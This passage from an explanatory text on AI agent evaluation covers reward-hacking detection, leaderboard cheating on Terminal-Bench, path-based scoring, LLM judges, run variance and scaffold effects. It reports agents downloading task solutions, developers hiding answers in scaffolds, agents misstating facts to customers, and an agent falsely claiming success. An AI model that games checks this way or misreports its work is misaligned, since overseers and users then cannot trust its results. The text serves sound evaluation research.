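This holds only if the labelled sample is representative. The sample is also small, so chance alone gives a 95% interval of about 68% to 99%. People judged 38 of its 53 runs (72%) to be copied, which is a more direct estimate. The true share seems most likely to be between 70% and 85%. GPT-5.5, HackDetect's usual judge, also produced 283 of the 494 runs, and Dubois and colleagues warn that models sometimes favour their own output. HackDetect flagged 65.0% of GPT-5.5's passes and 69.7% of Kimi-k2.6's, a difference that chance could easily explain.

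The distinction between looking up an answer and remembering one is also a little unclear. One AutoLab task asks for an efficient sorting network, a fixed series of comparisons that puts a list in order. The agent submitted a famous published design, and its log contained no sign of an independent search. HackDetect counted this as misleading credit. If the agent remembered the design, that verdict is hard to reconcile with leaving the three memorised answers on Frontier Science out of scope.

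### Agreement, and why spot checks miss rare behaviour

HackDetect and the human labellers agreed on 42 of the 53 runs, or 79%, counting the memorised answers as not copied. Some of that agreement would arise by chance. Since the labellers marked 72% of the runs as copied and HackDetect flagged 58%, they would have agreed on about 54% even if their verdicts had been unrelated. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

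$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.792 - 0.537}{1 - 0.537} \approx 0.55$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters most when the behaviour is rare. A judge that never flags anything then agrees with the human labels on almost every run, but its kappa is 0. Kappa does not distinguish missed cases from false alarms, so a team should also report precision and recall.

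Reading a few runs at random cannot replace a systematic search. If 0.3% of runs contain a case, as on Cybench, a reviewer who reads 50 runs has a 14% chance of seeing at least one. The reviewer would need to read about 1,000 runs for a 95% chance.

Automatic judges help, but rare shortcuts are a problem for them too. Suppose a judge catches 90% of runs with shortcuts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Among 10,000 runs, 30 of which contain shortcuts, it would correctly flag 27 and wrongly flag about 100, so people have to check the flagged runs.

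To learn what the judge missed, reviewers also have to read some of the runs it did not flag. Suppose a judge flags 100 of 10,000 runs and reviewers confirm 60. They then read 200 of the 9,900 unflagged runs and find one more case. That suggests the judge missed about 50 cases in total, but the 95% interval runs from one to about 270, so it may have found nearly all the shortcuts or fewer than a fifth of them. Dubois and colleagues suggest a broader first search, for example for any use of the internet, followed by a manual review of all the results. Most of the missed cases should then be among those results, which are far fewer than the unflagged runs.

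### When the scaffold supplies the answer

Sometimes the developer's software, not the model, provides the answer. Companies submit their own agents to the public leaderboard of Terminal-Bench, the test of command-line work, and the benchmark's *leaderboard integrity update* lists several such cases. OpenBlock had stored encrypted solutions inside its agent OB-1. The maintainers removed OB-1 from the leaderboard, and OpenBlock apologised. QuantFlow's agent Pilot copied each task's test folder into the environment during set-up, which the company called an accident.

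The agent ForgeCode starts each task by writing itself a file of instructions. In several runs, it downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in that file. Terminal-Bench treated this as reward hacking and set the scores of those runs to zero. It uses the word "cheating" only when submitters alter the benchmark or give their agent information about particular tasks, and then it removes the whole submission.

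Terminal-Bench now requires a trajectory for every passing run and has an LLM judge read them all, though submitters can challenge its verdicts. This review should catch an answer that appears in the agent's instructions before the agent has looked for one. It may miss a solution hidden in the scaffold's code, because the trajectory might show only a correct answer with very little work before it. Reviewers may need that code as well as the logs to find such solutions.

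Harbor offers 1,000 labelled runs for testing such judges. Of these, 469 have a problem in the software around the model, 373 involve a shortcut within the task, and 154 are clean. These proportions do not show how common each problem is. They also make the set a poor test of false alarms, because a judge that flagged every run would be correct about 85% of the time.

### What to publish with a score

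Outsiders can repeat a review only if they have the logs. *SWE-bench* publishes them for leaderboard entries, so when users discovered that agents could find fixes in a project's history, others could check how much this had affected earlier results. Public logs also helped CAISI, which had been allowing internet access on SWE-bench Verified and learned only from other evaluators' trajectories that they did not.

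Publishing every trajectory is risky because one that solves a task may end up in training data or in an agent's search results. Logs can also contain trade secrets or personal data. Kirgis and colleagues recommend removing sensitive details and giving independent evaluators controlled access to the rest. CAISI suggests publishing the logs for a representative subset of tasks and keeping the others private. An evaluator who cannot share any logs can still describe the configuration and the method of review.

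Readers also need to know which resources the agent was allowed to use, how the reviewers looked for shortcuts and how accurate they were, and which runs the team excluded or rescored. For the 200 bug-repair tasks, such a statement could be quite short:

> The agent had no internet access and could run the project's visible tests. It passed 120 of 200 tasks (60%). Three LLM judges reviewed all 200 runs and flagged 34 of the passes. Two programmers read those 34 and confirmed a shortcut in 18. We count those 18 as failures, which lowers the score to 51%. The programmers also read 40 of the 86 unflagged passes and found no shortcuts. We excluded no runs. Full logs are available to researchers on request.

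## Scoring the path as well as the result

A run can be free of shortcuts and still end in a pass that a customer or company would reject. Suppose an airline requires its agent to check a caller's identity before refunding a refundable ticket. An agent that skips the check and pays the refund leaves the database in the same state as one that follows the rule, so a grader that looks only at the final state passes both, even though the first agent would probably also pay an impostor. Such a grader also can't detect whether an agent looked something up or told a customer something false, because neither changes the database.

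Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, describe a τ-bench run in which a customer with a delayed flight falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up the profile, which listed a regular membership, but then passed the case to a human colleague with a note calling the customer a Gold member. The run counted as a success because the agent had made the lookup and left the database unchanged. In another run that counted as a success, Kimi-K2-Thinking booked the right flights but told the customer that one left at 5 pm, when it actually left at 11 pm.

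### Five ways to score a path

| Method | What the evaluator checks | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Milestones | How many intermediate goals the agent reached | Valid routes that skip a milestone lose credit |
| Forbidden actions | Whether the agent did anything on a list of banned actions | Harmful actions that nobody listed go unpunished |
| Reference path | How closely the actions match a known solution | Every other valid route loses credit |
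| Steps or cost | How many steps, or how much time or money, the run took | Careful checking looks like waste |
| Rubric with an LLM judge | Whether the run meets written criteria | The judge misreads the run |

A list of forbidden actions restricts the agent least, since it permits every route that avoids them. A reference path restricts it most.

Step counts are hard to compare between agents. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested agents on 305 desktop tasks divided into 2,814 subgoals. Kimi K3 averaged 42 steps per task and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 53, but Kimi K3 wrote about three times as much text, possibly because it packed several actions into each step. Cost is more useful if the evaluator reports it separately. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 74.4% of the tasks at $0.51 each, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed 74.8% at $9.56 each.

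### Four milestones out of five

Suppose an evaluator sets five equally weighted milestones for a bug-repair task. Agent A reaches the first four, but its patch doesn't work. Agent B works out the cause from the bug report. It fixes a different file, which had been passing wrong values to the one the evaluator expected it to change.

| Milestone | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the error | yes | no |
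| Opens the expected file | yes | no |
| Edits the expected function | yes | no |
| Runs the project's tests | yes | yes |
| Passes the hidden tests | no | yes |
| Score | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Agent B, which repaired the bug, gets half the score of agent A, which didn't. Giving the last milestone more weight helps only partly. B overtakes A only when that milestone carries more than 3/7 (43%) of the total weight, and at 50% B still gets only 0.625 for a sound repair.

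The evaluator could instead give every success a 1 and use milestones only to distinguish between failures. That treats B fairly, but the average score can still be misleading. An agent that fails all ten tasks but scores 0.8 on each would rank above one that completes seven and scores 0 on the other three.

Partial credit also changes how real agents rank. In *OSWorld-Pro*, GPT-5.6 Luna completed 93.2% of the feasible subgoals and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 86.7%, but Opus finished more whole tasks (77.7% against 74.4%). That three-point difference could be chance. Still, a reader who saw only the subgoal scores would think Luna was clearly ahead, which the whole-task results don't support.

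### Successful runs that broke the rules

Cao and colleagues measured how often τ-bench successes hide violations. Three models attempted each shop and airline task four times. GPT-5 then judged every run with six questions:

- Did the agent's actions follow the company's rules?
- Did it describe those rules correctly?
- Did it do what it claimed to have done?
- Did it report prices, times and other data accurately?
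- Did it respect the customer's wishes?
- Did it answer the customer's questions?

A success survived only if all six answers were yes.

| Success rate | GPT-5 | Kimi-K2-Thinking | Mistral-Large-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, original | 79% | 61% | 68% |
| Shop, with the six checks | 58% | 27% | 16% |
| Airline, original | 60% | 48% | 40% |
| Airline, with the six checks | 44% | 30% | 9% |

Depending on the model and domain, 27% to 78% of the successes had at least one violation. Cao and colleagues call these *corrupt successes*. On the shop tasks, applying the checks moved Mistral from second place to last.

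The researchers read all 131 airline runs that the judge flagged and confirmed 124 of them. The judge therefore raised few false alarms there, though it may have missed other violations.

"Corrupt" is too strong for some of these runs. One agent cancelled a booking against the rules. Another correctly said that basic economy tickets can't be modified but left out an exception for cabin upgrades. Both runs lose all credit, so the percentages don't show how many successes an airline would have to undo. Cao and colleagues suggest weighting violations by risk.

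*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions, has LLM judges check each run against them, and distinguishes minor violations from critical ones. In one airline run, the agent correctly cancelled two duplicate bookings but scored 85 out of 100. It lost points partly for remarks such as saying that the itinerary "now makes more sense". AgentPex also flagged the agent for not looking up the bookings again after cancelling them, because that step was in a plan that a language model had predicted for the task. Checking again is sensible, but a path score that includes such plans can penalise an agent for not working the way another model predicted.

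Final-state graders can penalise valid alternatives too. In one of Cao and colleagues' cases, a customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a ticket, but the rules did not allow the agent to do so. GPT-5 refused, then offered to book a new flight, which the rules permitted. The simulated customer accepted and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never made the booking, and the run passed. If the agent had booked the flight, the grader would have failed the run, because the task's designers expected an unchanged database.

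### How accurately language models judge whole runs

Checking whether an agent described a rule correctly usually requires a reader, and for thousands of runs that reader will be an LLM judge. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 such judges with six experts, who labelled 1,302 runs by web agents. In a subset of runs labelled by two experts each, the experts agreed 89.3% of the time about whether the agent had succeeded.

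No judge had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs that each judge marked as successful had failed. The benchmarks' own rules had a precision of 83.8% but recognised only 55.9% of the successful runs. For example, one rule rejected a full sentence because it contained more than the reference answer, "Acadia National Park". For the GPT-4o agent on the WebArena tasks, the success rate was 42% according to the experts, 50% according to a GPT-4o judge and 26% according to the rules.

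The judges sometimes trusted the agent's account of its own work. One agent failed several times to apply a search filter, then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim.

Judging conduct was harder still. A GPT-4o mini judge found 71% of the runs in which unnecessary actions could have had side effects, but only 7% of its flags were correct. At most a tenth of all runs can therefore have been of this kind, so flagging runs at random might have worked about as well.

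Newer models do much better on narrow questions. In *OSWorld-Pro*, GPT-5.6 Sol was correct in 94.1% of cases when judging whether the agent had completed a subgoal, close to the 95.6% for an independent human reviewer. It was further behind people in judging whether a step made progress (74.7 out of 100, compared with 94.1) and whether a subgoal was possible (61.9, compared with 91.6).

Even 94.1% may be too low for deciding whether an agent completed a whole task. The tasks average 9.2 subgoals, so if the judge's errors were independent, it would get every subgoal right in only about 57% of tasks. The real figure is probably higher because errors tend to cluster in difficult runs. A wrong verdict on one subgoal also doesn't always change the result for the task.

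The design of the judge also matters. *iOSWorld* (2026) compares two automated judges with people on 128 runs by phone agents. One judge gave an average rubric score of 0.83, while people gave 0.70. It wrongly credited 188 criteria, compared with 79 for the other judge. People also disagree with each other about whether a run succeeded. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), pairs of annotators agreed 88.4% of the time, so some disagreement between automated judges and people probably comes from tasks where success is debatable.

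### DynSTEER: judging a run in stages

A judge that reads a whole run can overlook a mistake in the middle, while one that scores every step may penalise harmless retries. *DynSTEER* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the run into stages that end at milestones.

Before a run, DynSTEER uses a language model to draft several plans from the task description. It keeps the milestones that appear in most of the valid plans, records which must come before others, and lists dangerous actions. During the run, it gives credit for a milestone only if the agent has already reached its prerequisites. It scores each stage on qualities such as progress, safety and efficiency, and uses a stronger review where the previous stage scored badly or the judge was uncertain. It can stop a run after a dangerous action, persistently poor work or a long period without progress.

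Shi and colleagues compared this with whole-run scoring on recorded runs by four models. They used 509 tasks from ToolSandbox, a test of tool use, and 39 from SWE-bench Pro. A measure of how clearly the scores separate the models rose by 85% on ToolSandbox and 164% on SWE-bench Pro. Stopping early would have saved 17.7% of the steps on ToolSandbox and 8.4% on SWE-bench Pro.

Wider separation does not make a score more valid. A grader that unfairly penalized one model's style would also separate the models. DynSTEER reversed the order of one of the six pairs of models on ToolSandbox and two on SWE-bench Pro, and the separation measure doesn't show which order is right. Much of the gain in separation depends on early stopping. In a smaller experiment on ToolSandbox, about four fifths of the gain disappeared when Shi and colleagues turned early stopping off. An evaluator who wants to count stopped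 runs as failures should first let a sample of them finish, to see how many recover.

The majority rule allows some variety, but an agent that takes an unusual but valid route may still miss a milestone that most plans contain. The lists of dangerous actions are also incomplete. For ToolSandbox, DynSTEER found about 75% of the forbidden actions that experts listed.

### What simulations for people showed

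Examiners faced the same choice when they began using computer simulations. In field tests in 1989 and 1990, the US National Board of Medical Examiners had candidates treat a simulated patient by typing whatever orders they liked. According to *Scoring Computerized Patient Simulations*, a committee specified which actions were essential to take or avoid, and candidates got partial credit for timing and order. *Scoring performance on computer-based patient simulations* (Downs, Marasigan and colleagues, 1999) describes an alternative that scores each request for clinical information by the expected value of that information and needs no fixed route.

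The best evidence for path scores comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate Assessment via Process Data*. They used an international survey in which adults solved problems in simulated email programs, web browsers and spreadsheets while software logged every action. For 2,304 people who had done all 14 tasks, they repeatedly split the tasks into two sets of seven, estimated ability from one set and checked the estimate against results on the other. Scores that used the logs of only four tasks predicted those results about as well as scores based on the outcomes of all seven.

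The two kinds of score differed most for people who worked inefficiently or slipped at the end. Some people answered correctly but received lower path scores because they typed a long list of email recipients by hand when they could have pressed "Reply to all". Others forgot to click "Send" but received higher path scores because they had written the right email. When the two scores disagreed, the path score better predicted how someone would do on similar tasks.

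Zhang and colleagues warn that scoring the path doesn't settle whether a test is valid, and that marking down a correct answer for its method is controversial. The people in the survey may not have known that their method could count, but an agent's developer can find out which actions earn credit and train the agent to produce them. The agent's use of "Reply to all" would then predict little about its ability on other tasks.

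Detailed checklists have a mixed record in medical training. *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* found a correlation of only 0.19 between checklist scores and overall ratings of the same performances, and calls the checklist the "weakest link" because of its poor reliability. *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* tested 45 physicians on heart ultrasound and found that a checklist distinguished levels of expertise and was more reliable than the overall rating. Its items used a five-point scale instead of yes or no, which may explain the better result. A list of milestones for agents usually resembles the yes-or-no version, so its score may be less reliable than its precision suggests.

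### When the path should decide the result

To decide how to use a path score, an evaluator can ask whether the user would reject a correct result because of how the agent got it. An airline would reject a refund paid without an identity check. The check is therefore part of the construct, and an agent should pass only if

$$s(x_T) \times c(\tau) = 1$$

where $s(x_T)$ is again the score for the final state, and $c(\tau)$ is 1 if the trajectory contains every required step and no forbidden action. Multiplying the two prevents an agent from making up for a missing identity check with polite replies or a quick refund.

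The agent's instructions have to state such a rule, and the log has to show whether the agent followed it. The grader should also check whether the step achieved its purpose. In the Gold member case, the agent made the lookup that the grader required and then ignored the result. Training on that grader could teach an agent to perform required steps without using their results.

A small number of conditions is best. If a judge checks six conditions and wrongly reports a violation of each in 2% of clean runs, and the errors are independent, about 11% of clean successes will be scored as failures. Checks that software can make from the log, such as whether identity verification succeeded before the payment, avoid most of this problem.

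Milestones such as opening the expected file are useful for diagnosis, but the evaluator should report them separately from the success rate, because a programmer would accept a sound patch even if the agent never opened that file. In *OSWorld-Pro*, only 39% of Minimax M3's clicks made progress, compared with 92.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, and M3 often missed the button it was aiming for. Claude Sonnet 5 spent an average of 40 steps on impossible subgoals, while Claude Opus 5 spent fewer than ten. Developers would fix these two problems in different ways, but they couldn't identify either from a success rate. Once they tune an agent to improve one of these diagnostic figures, however, that figure becomes another target, and they need fresh evidence that the agent's work has improved as well.

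Some claims can be tested without a path score. If a client only wants a faster program and experts would write it in many different ways, a list of expected steps mostly measures how closely the agent's approach matches that of whoever wrote the list. The evaluator would do better to spend the effort on testing the program.

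## Repeating runs and varying the scaffold

The team in the bug-repair example ran each of its 200 tasks once, in one scaffold, and 120 runs passed. If the team repeated the test, the score would probably change, and it might change a lot in a different scaffold. Repeated runs, new tasks and additional scaffolds all cost money, and each reduces a different kind of error.

### How a few words change a run

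In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models on SWE-bench Verified, each in two scaffolds and at two settings of the *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 runs. The gap between a combination's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

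At temperature zero the model should always pick the most likely token, but the scores varied about as much as at higher temperatures. Servers process many requests together, which can cause tiny rounding differences that change the model's choice when two tokens are almost equally likely. In one task, the agent had to change Django's `Paginator` class so that programmers could loop over it directly. Two runs at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". In the first run, the agent looked in a single file and later inserted its code in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched a whole directory, studied the code more carefully and solved the task.

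Each step in a run depends on the steps before it, so an early difference can affect the whole run. Runs of the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of the trajectory. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of office work, attributes the large variation on its most complex tasks to their many decision points. On one expense-claims task, a Qwen model's best run matched Claude Opus's best score of 0.80, but Qwen did not reach that score again.

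The ten scores in a combination typically had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with this much variation, a team needs to run the whole benchmark nine times per agent for an 80% chance of detecting a two-point improvement, and 36 times for a one-point improvement.

Those calculations apply only to the same 500 tasks. If an agent solves 35% of them in a single run, that score estimates its success rate on similar bugs with a standard error of about 2.1 points. If run-to-run variation alone contributes a standard error of 1.5 points, repeating the run indefinitely would still leave a standard error of about 1.5 points, because the team might have drawn unusually easy or hard tasks.

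### Solved on average, once or every time

Suppose an agent solves a task in 80% of its runs, and the runs are independent.

| Attempts | Average success rate | At least one success | Success every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 80% | 99.2% | 51.2% |
| 5 | 80% | 99.97% | 32.8% |
| 10 | 80% | almost 100% | 10.7% |

The last column is pass^k, the consistency measure from the airline example. Researchers call success in at least one of $k$ runs *pass@k*. Pass@k is useful to a programmer who can request five patches and identify one that works. An airline needs pass^k if it wants every customer with the same request to get the right answer.

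Neither can be calculated from a benchmark's average score alone. For a task that an agent attempted $r$ times and solved $c$ times, the estimates are

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{r}{k} \qquad\qquad \text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{r-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{r}{k}$$

A benchmark's figures are averages over its tasks. The first formula gives the share of possible sets of $k$ runs in which every run succeeds. With eight successes in ten runs, every run succeeds in 56 of the 252 sets of five, or 22%. That is below the 33% in the table because ten runs give only a rough estimate for one task. Over many batches of ten runs, the estimates would average 33%.

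One agent in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34.4% of the tasks on average, 52.9% at least once in five runs and 15.5% every time. If it had a 34.4% chance on every task, it would be expected to solve about 88% at least once and 0.5% every time. The agent must therefore solve some tasks almost always and many almost never. Consistency is also low in *ORAgentBench* (2026), a test of planning and optimisation problems, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the Claude Code scaffold solved 47 of 107 tasks at least once in three runs but only 14 every time.

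### The same model in another scaffold

Many papers call the scaffold a *harness*. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in a general-purpose scaffold, while GPT-5 solved 46% and 12%. SWE-agent was designed for this kind of task, so scores would probably differ less between two products that a buyer would seriously consider for it.

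In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran ten models in seven popular scaffolds on 274 work tasks. Nine of the models had average scores 5.0 to 9.5 points out of 100 higher in their best scaffold than in their worst, and for Qwen3.8-27B the difference was 39.2 points. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked first in six of the seven scaffolds, but the order of the models below it changed from scaffold to scaffold. Kimi-K3, for example, tied for third in OpenCode and came ninth in Claude Code.

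Some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance, because Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once per task. If each score had a standard error of 1.5 points, the highest and lowest of seven equally good scaffolds would differ by about four points on average, far less than Qwen's 39-point gap.

The best scaffold for a model can also depend on the tasks. In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), the best scaffold differed between benchmarks for four of five models. A deciding factor was often whether the scaffold reported a failed action in a form the model could use to correct the action. *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that changing the scaffold can also reverse the ranking of models within a benchmark.

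*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tests four models on compliance with banking rules. One model ranked first when a second step reviewed its answers (93.6% correct) and last when it had to search for the bank's policy (82.1%). The exact ranks are uncertain because models with adjacent ranks have overlapping intervals.

Changing the scaffold does not always change how models rank. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code kept the same order in three scaffold settings on 36 AI research tasks. Changing the scaffold moved a model's best score in three runs by at most 0.035 and its average by up to 0.055, so the scaffold mainly affected consistency. However, all the scaffolds were established coding tools, and the three models may differ too much in ability for the scaffold to change their order.

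A scaffold can also hide differences between models by doing parts of the task for them. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examined a data-collection test whose scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results. On one task, seven models produced identical submissions in all five repetitions. When the models had to do these steps themselves, their average accuracies ranged from 0 to 1.

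### Generalizability theory

A pupil's essay mark similarly depends not only on the pupil's writing ability, but also on the topic and the teacher who marks it. *Generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, estimates how much each of these contributes.

The *object of measurement* is what the evaluator wants to compare, here the pupils. The *facets* are the conditions that could have been different, here the topics and teachers. A *variance component* is the amount of variation in the marks that comes from one source, such as differences between pupils.

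Some components come from combinations of sources. For example, a teacher who particularly likes one pupil's style changes the order of the pupils, whereas a teacher who takes five marks off every essay does not. The effect of that preference is part of the *interaction* between pupil and teacher. If several teachers mark each essay, such preferences partly cancel out.

The method starts with a *generalizability study*, which estimates the components from existing scores. A *decision study* then uses them to predict how reliable the results would be with, say, twice as many topics or one more teacher.

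Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, apply this to AI agents. If the object of measurement is the model, and the facets are tasks and scaffolds, the reliability of a ranking of models is

$$E\rho^2_M = \frac{\sigma^2_M}{\sigma^2_M + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{IM}}{n_i} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{MA}}{n_a} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{IMA,e}}{n_i n_a}}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of tasks and $n_a$ the number of scaffolds. The components are:

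- $\sigma^2_M$: lasting differences between models.
- $\sigma^2_{IM}$: some models do better on particular tasks.
- $\sigma^2_{MA}$: some models do better in particular scaffolds.
- $\sigma^2_{IMA,e}$: everything else, including run-to-run variation.

Task difficulty and a scaffold's general quality don't appear, because they affect all models equally when the models face the same conditions. Hardy and colleagues measure variance on the log-odds scale, where their statistical model sets the last component at $\pi^2/3$, or about 3.29.

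### Spending 150 runs

Suppose the first three components are 1, 2 and 0.5, and a team can afford 150 runs per model. With 150 tasks in one scaffold, the reliability is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \frac{2}{150} + \frac{0.5}{1} + \frac{3.29}{150}} \approx 0.65$$

With 50 tasks in each of three scaffolds, it is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \frac{2}{50} + \frac{0.5}{3} + \frac{3.29}{150}} \approx 0.81$$

If models' abilities and the errors follow normal distributions, a test with a reliability of 0.65 puts two randomly chosen models in the right order about 80% of the time. At 0.81, it does so about 86% of the time.

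| Scaffolds | Tasks | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 50 | 0.81 |
| 6 | 25 | 0.84 |
| 30 | 5 | 0.70 |
| 1 | unlimited | 0.67 |

If the team uses only one scaffold, reliability cannot exceed 1/1.5, or 0.67, even with unlimited tasks, because adding tasks removes every error except the 0.5 that comes from some models happening to suit that scaffold. With 30 scaffolds, the team can run only five tasks, so the ranking depends too much on which five it chose.

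Repeated runs help less here than new tasks. If the team ran 50 tasks three times each in one scaffold, the reliability would be at most 0.64, slightly below the 0.65 for 150 different tasks. Both approaches average out run-to-run variation, but new tasks also show how the models handle different bugs.

The best use of the budget depends on the claim being tested. To rank models, it is often best to add a second and third scaffold, though the formula doesn't account for the work of setting them up. A company that wants to know how well its own product repairs bugs should keep the product's scaffold and add tasks. Repeated runs are necessary for measuring consistency and useful for detecting a small improvement on a fixed set of tasks.

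### Ranking systems and ranking models

A company choosing between finished products is paying partly for a good match between model and scaffold. The object of measurement is then the model and scaffold together, so $\sigma^2_{MA}$ counts as a real difference instead of an error. Suppose, in the example, that scaffolds also vary in quality by 0.5 and in how well they suit particular tasks by 1. The same 150 tasks would then rank the combined systems with a reliability of 0.98, compared with only 0.65 for ranking the models.

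Hardy and colleagues found this pattern in real results. They analysed 22 benchmarks, nine from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and 13 from the Harbor Index. The estimates for individual benchmarks come only from the nine leaderboard benchmarks, which provided 29,923 runs by 54 models in 13 scaffolds. Reliability ranged from 0.94 to 0.99 for fixed systems and from 0.15 to 0.84 for models.

| Benchmark | Systems | Models | Models, unlimited tasks |
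|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web (websites) | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| τ-bench, airline | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing research) | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.89 |

Adding tasks to Online-Mind2Web, which already has 300, would barely improve its ranking of models. Across the nine benchmarks, unlimited tasks would raise reliability by at most 0.10. Hardy and colleagues estimated how well the rankings from two scaffolds would agree, on a scale where 1 means full agreement. The estimates ranged from 0.15 to 0.85, but the lowest had a 95% interval from almost 0 to 0.58.

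Pooling benchmarks helps when the claim is about agents' work in general. With the same number of tasks, predicted reliability rises from about 0.44 for a single benchmark to 0.75 when the tasks are spread over all nine, because a model's particular strength on one benchmark counts for less. Running all nine in full costs over $47,000. Running about 14 tasks from each would cost $8,144, with a predicted reliability of about 0.71. Pooling doesn't help a team that only cares about bug repair, since most of the nine test something else.

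A benchmark can rank models reliably even when their scores are unreliable. If a scaffold adds ten points to every model, the order stays the same, but more models may pass a minimum score for release. Hardy and colleagues found that scores were less reliable than rankings on all nine benchmarks, and that the reliability of scores was close to zero on several. They advise against using these benchmarks for decisions that depend on an absolute score.

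### Why studies disagree about the scaffold's share

Published estimates of how much the scaffold matters differ greatly, partly because they are shares of different totals. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, with direct questions and in three scaffolds. The type of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in individual results, and the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) ran five models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks and attributed about a quarter of the variation in average scores to the scaffold and its interaction with the model. Averaging over the tasks removed most of the effect of individual tasks from that total.

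In the worked example, the model-by-scaffold component is 0.5, about 7% of the four components' total of 6.79. But averaging over 150 tasks removes most of the rest, so this component makes up 93% of the error in a ranking from one scaffold.

Scaffolds can also affect models in opposite directions, which Gringras's 0.5% does not show. One of his scaffolds split each question across several model calls and often dropped the multiple-choice options. On a test of whether models flatter users, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower in this scaffold than with direct questions, while Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher. Such changes largely cancel in the average but can reverse a ranking.

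Gringras estimated the reliability of a combined safety score at 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. With six models and four very different benchmarks, the estimate is too imprecise to show whether the combined score is useless or quite good. The result does support his advice not to base a release decision on that score alone.

Zhang and colleagues' comparison of scaffolds on τ-bench is also inconclusive. They tested three models in the benchmark's four scaffolds, and changing the scaffold shifted one model's success rate by up to 0.267. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one scaffold and came last in another. The choice of scaffold explained 2.9% of the variation, while the choice of model explained 0.8%. But they ran each combination on only 15 tasks, once per task, so 0.267 is a difference of four tasks, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

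In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) kept the basic scaffold fixed and varied what the user controls: the information in the instructions, the reasoning mode, requests to check the answer, the time limit and the size of the model. They ran 432 combinations five times each on four scientific tasks. Three of the tasks required the agent to operate a specialised program that could do better than the model alone. Among genuine attempts at these three, about 54% of the variation in scores was between repeated runs of the same combination.

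The information in the instructions had the largest effect, much larger than that of the model's size. The instructions ranged from nothing beyond the task description to a full recipe for solving the task, so this result depends on how far apart the researchers set the extremes. With another model, Claude Sonnet 5, the time limit mattered most. Two evaluators who use the same model and scaffold but give different instructions may therefore get very different scores.

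### What the reliability estimates assume

The formula treats the scaffolds in a study as a random sample of all those the claim covers, but developers choose them, and some build a scaffold for one benchmark. Most of the nine benchmarks compare a general scaffold with a specialised one, which may exaggerate how much rankings would change between two ordinary products.

Each of the nine benchmarks also has results from only two or three scaffolds, and on three of the benchmarks most models ran in only one. USACO, a set of programming-contest problems, has results for 13 models but only 14 pairs of model and scaffold, so only one model ran in both scaffolds. Most combinations of task, model and scaffold were run only once, so Hardy and colleagues cannot tell whether a model does unusually well on a particular task in a particular scaffold or whether the result is run-to-run variation.

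Reliability also depends on which models the evaluator compares. If the models in the worked example were more alike, with a variance of 0.25 instead of 1, the reliability of 150 tasks in one scaffold would fall from 0.65 to 0.32. A benchmark that ranked older models well may therefore fail to distinguish this year's best ones, even if its tasks are as good as before.

A contaminated score can be perfectly reliable. Suppose 20 of the team's 120 passes rely on memorised fixes for bugs that the agent could not otherwise repair. The agent may well pass those 20 tasks in every run and with every scaffold. More repetitions would help the team measure the 60% pass rate more precisely, although the agent can repair only 50% of the bugs without memorised fixes. If some models have memorised more fixes than others, the formula includes that lasting difference in $\sigma^2_M$, so contamination can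 raise the reported reliability.

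## Comparing scores with work outside the test

More runs and more scaffolds can make the team's 60% more precise, but they can't show whether the agent is useful to the people who maintain the software. Showing that requires *criterion evidence*, which compares the score with a *criterion*, an outcome that people care about for its own sake. The criterion for a school-leaving exam might be first-year university marks, and for bug repair it might be how many patches a project's maintainers accept.

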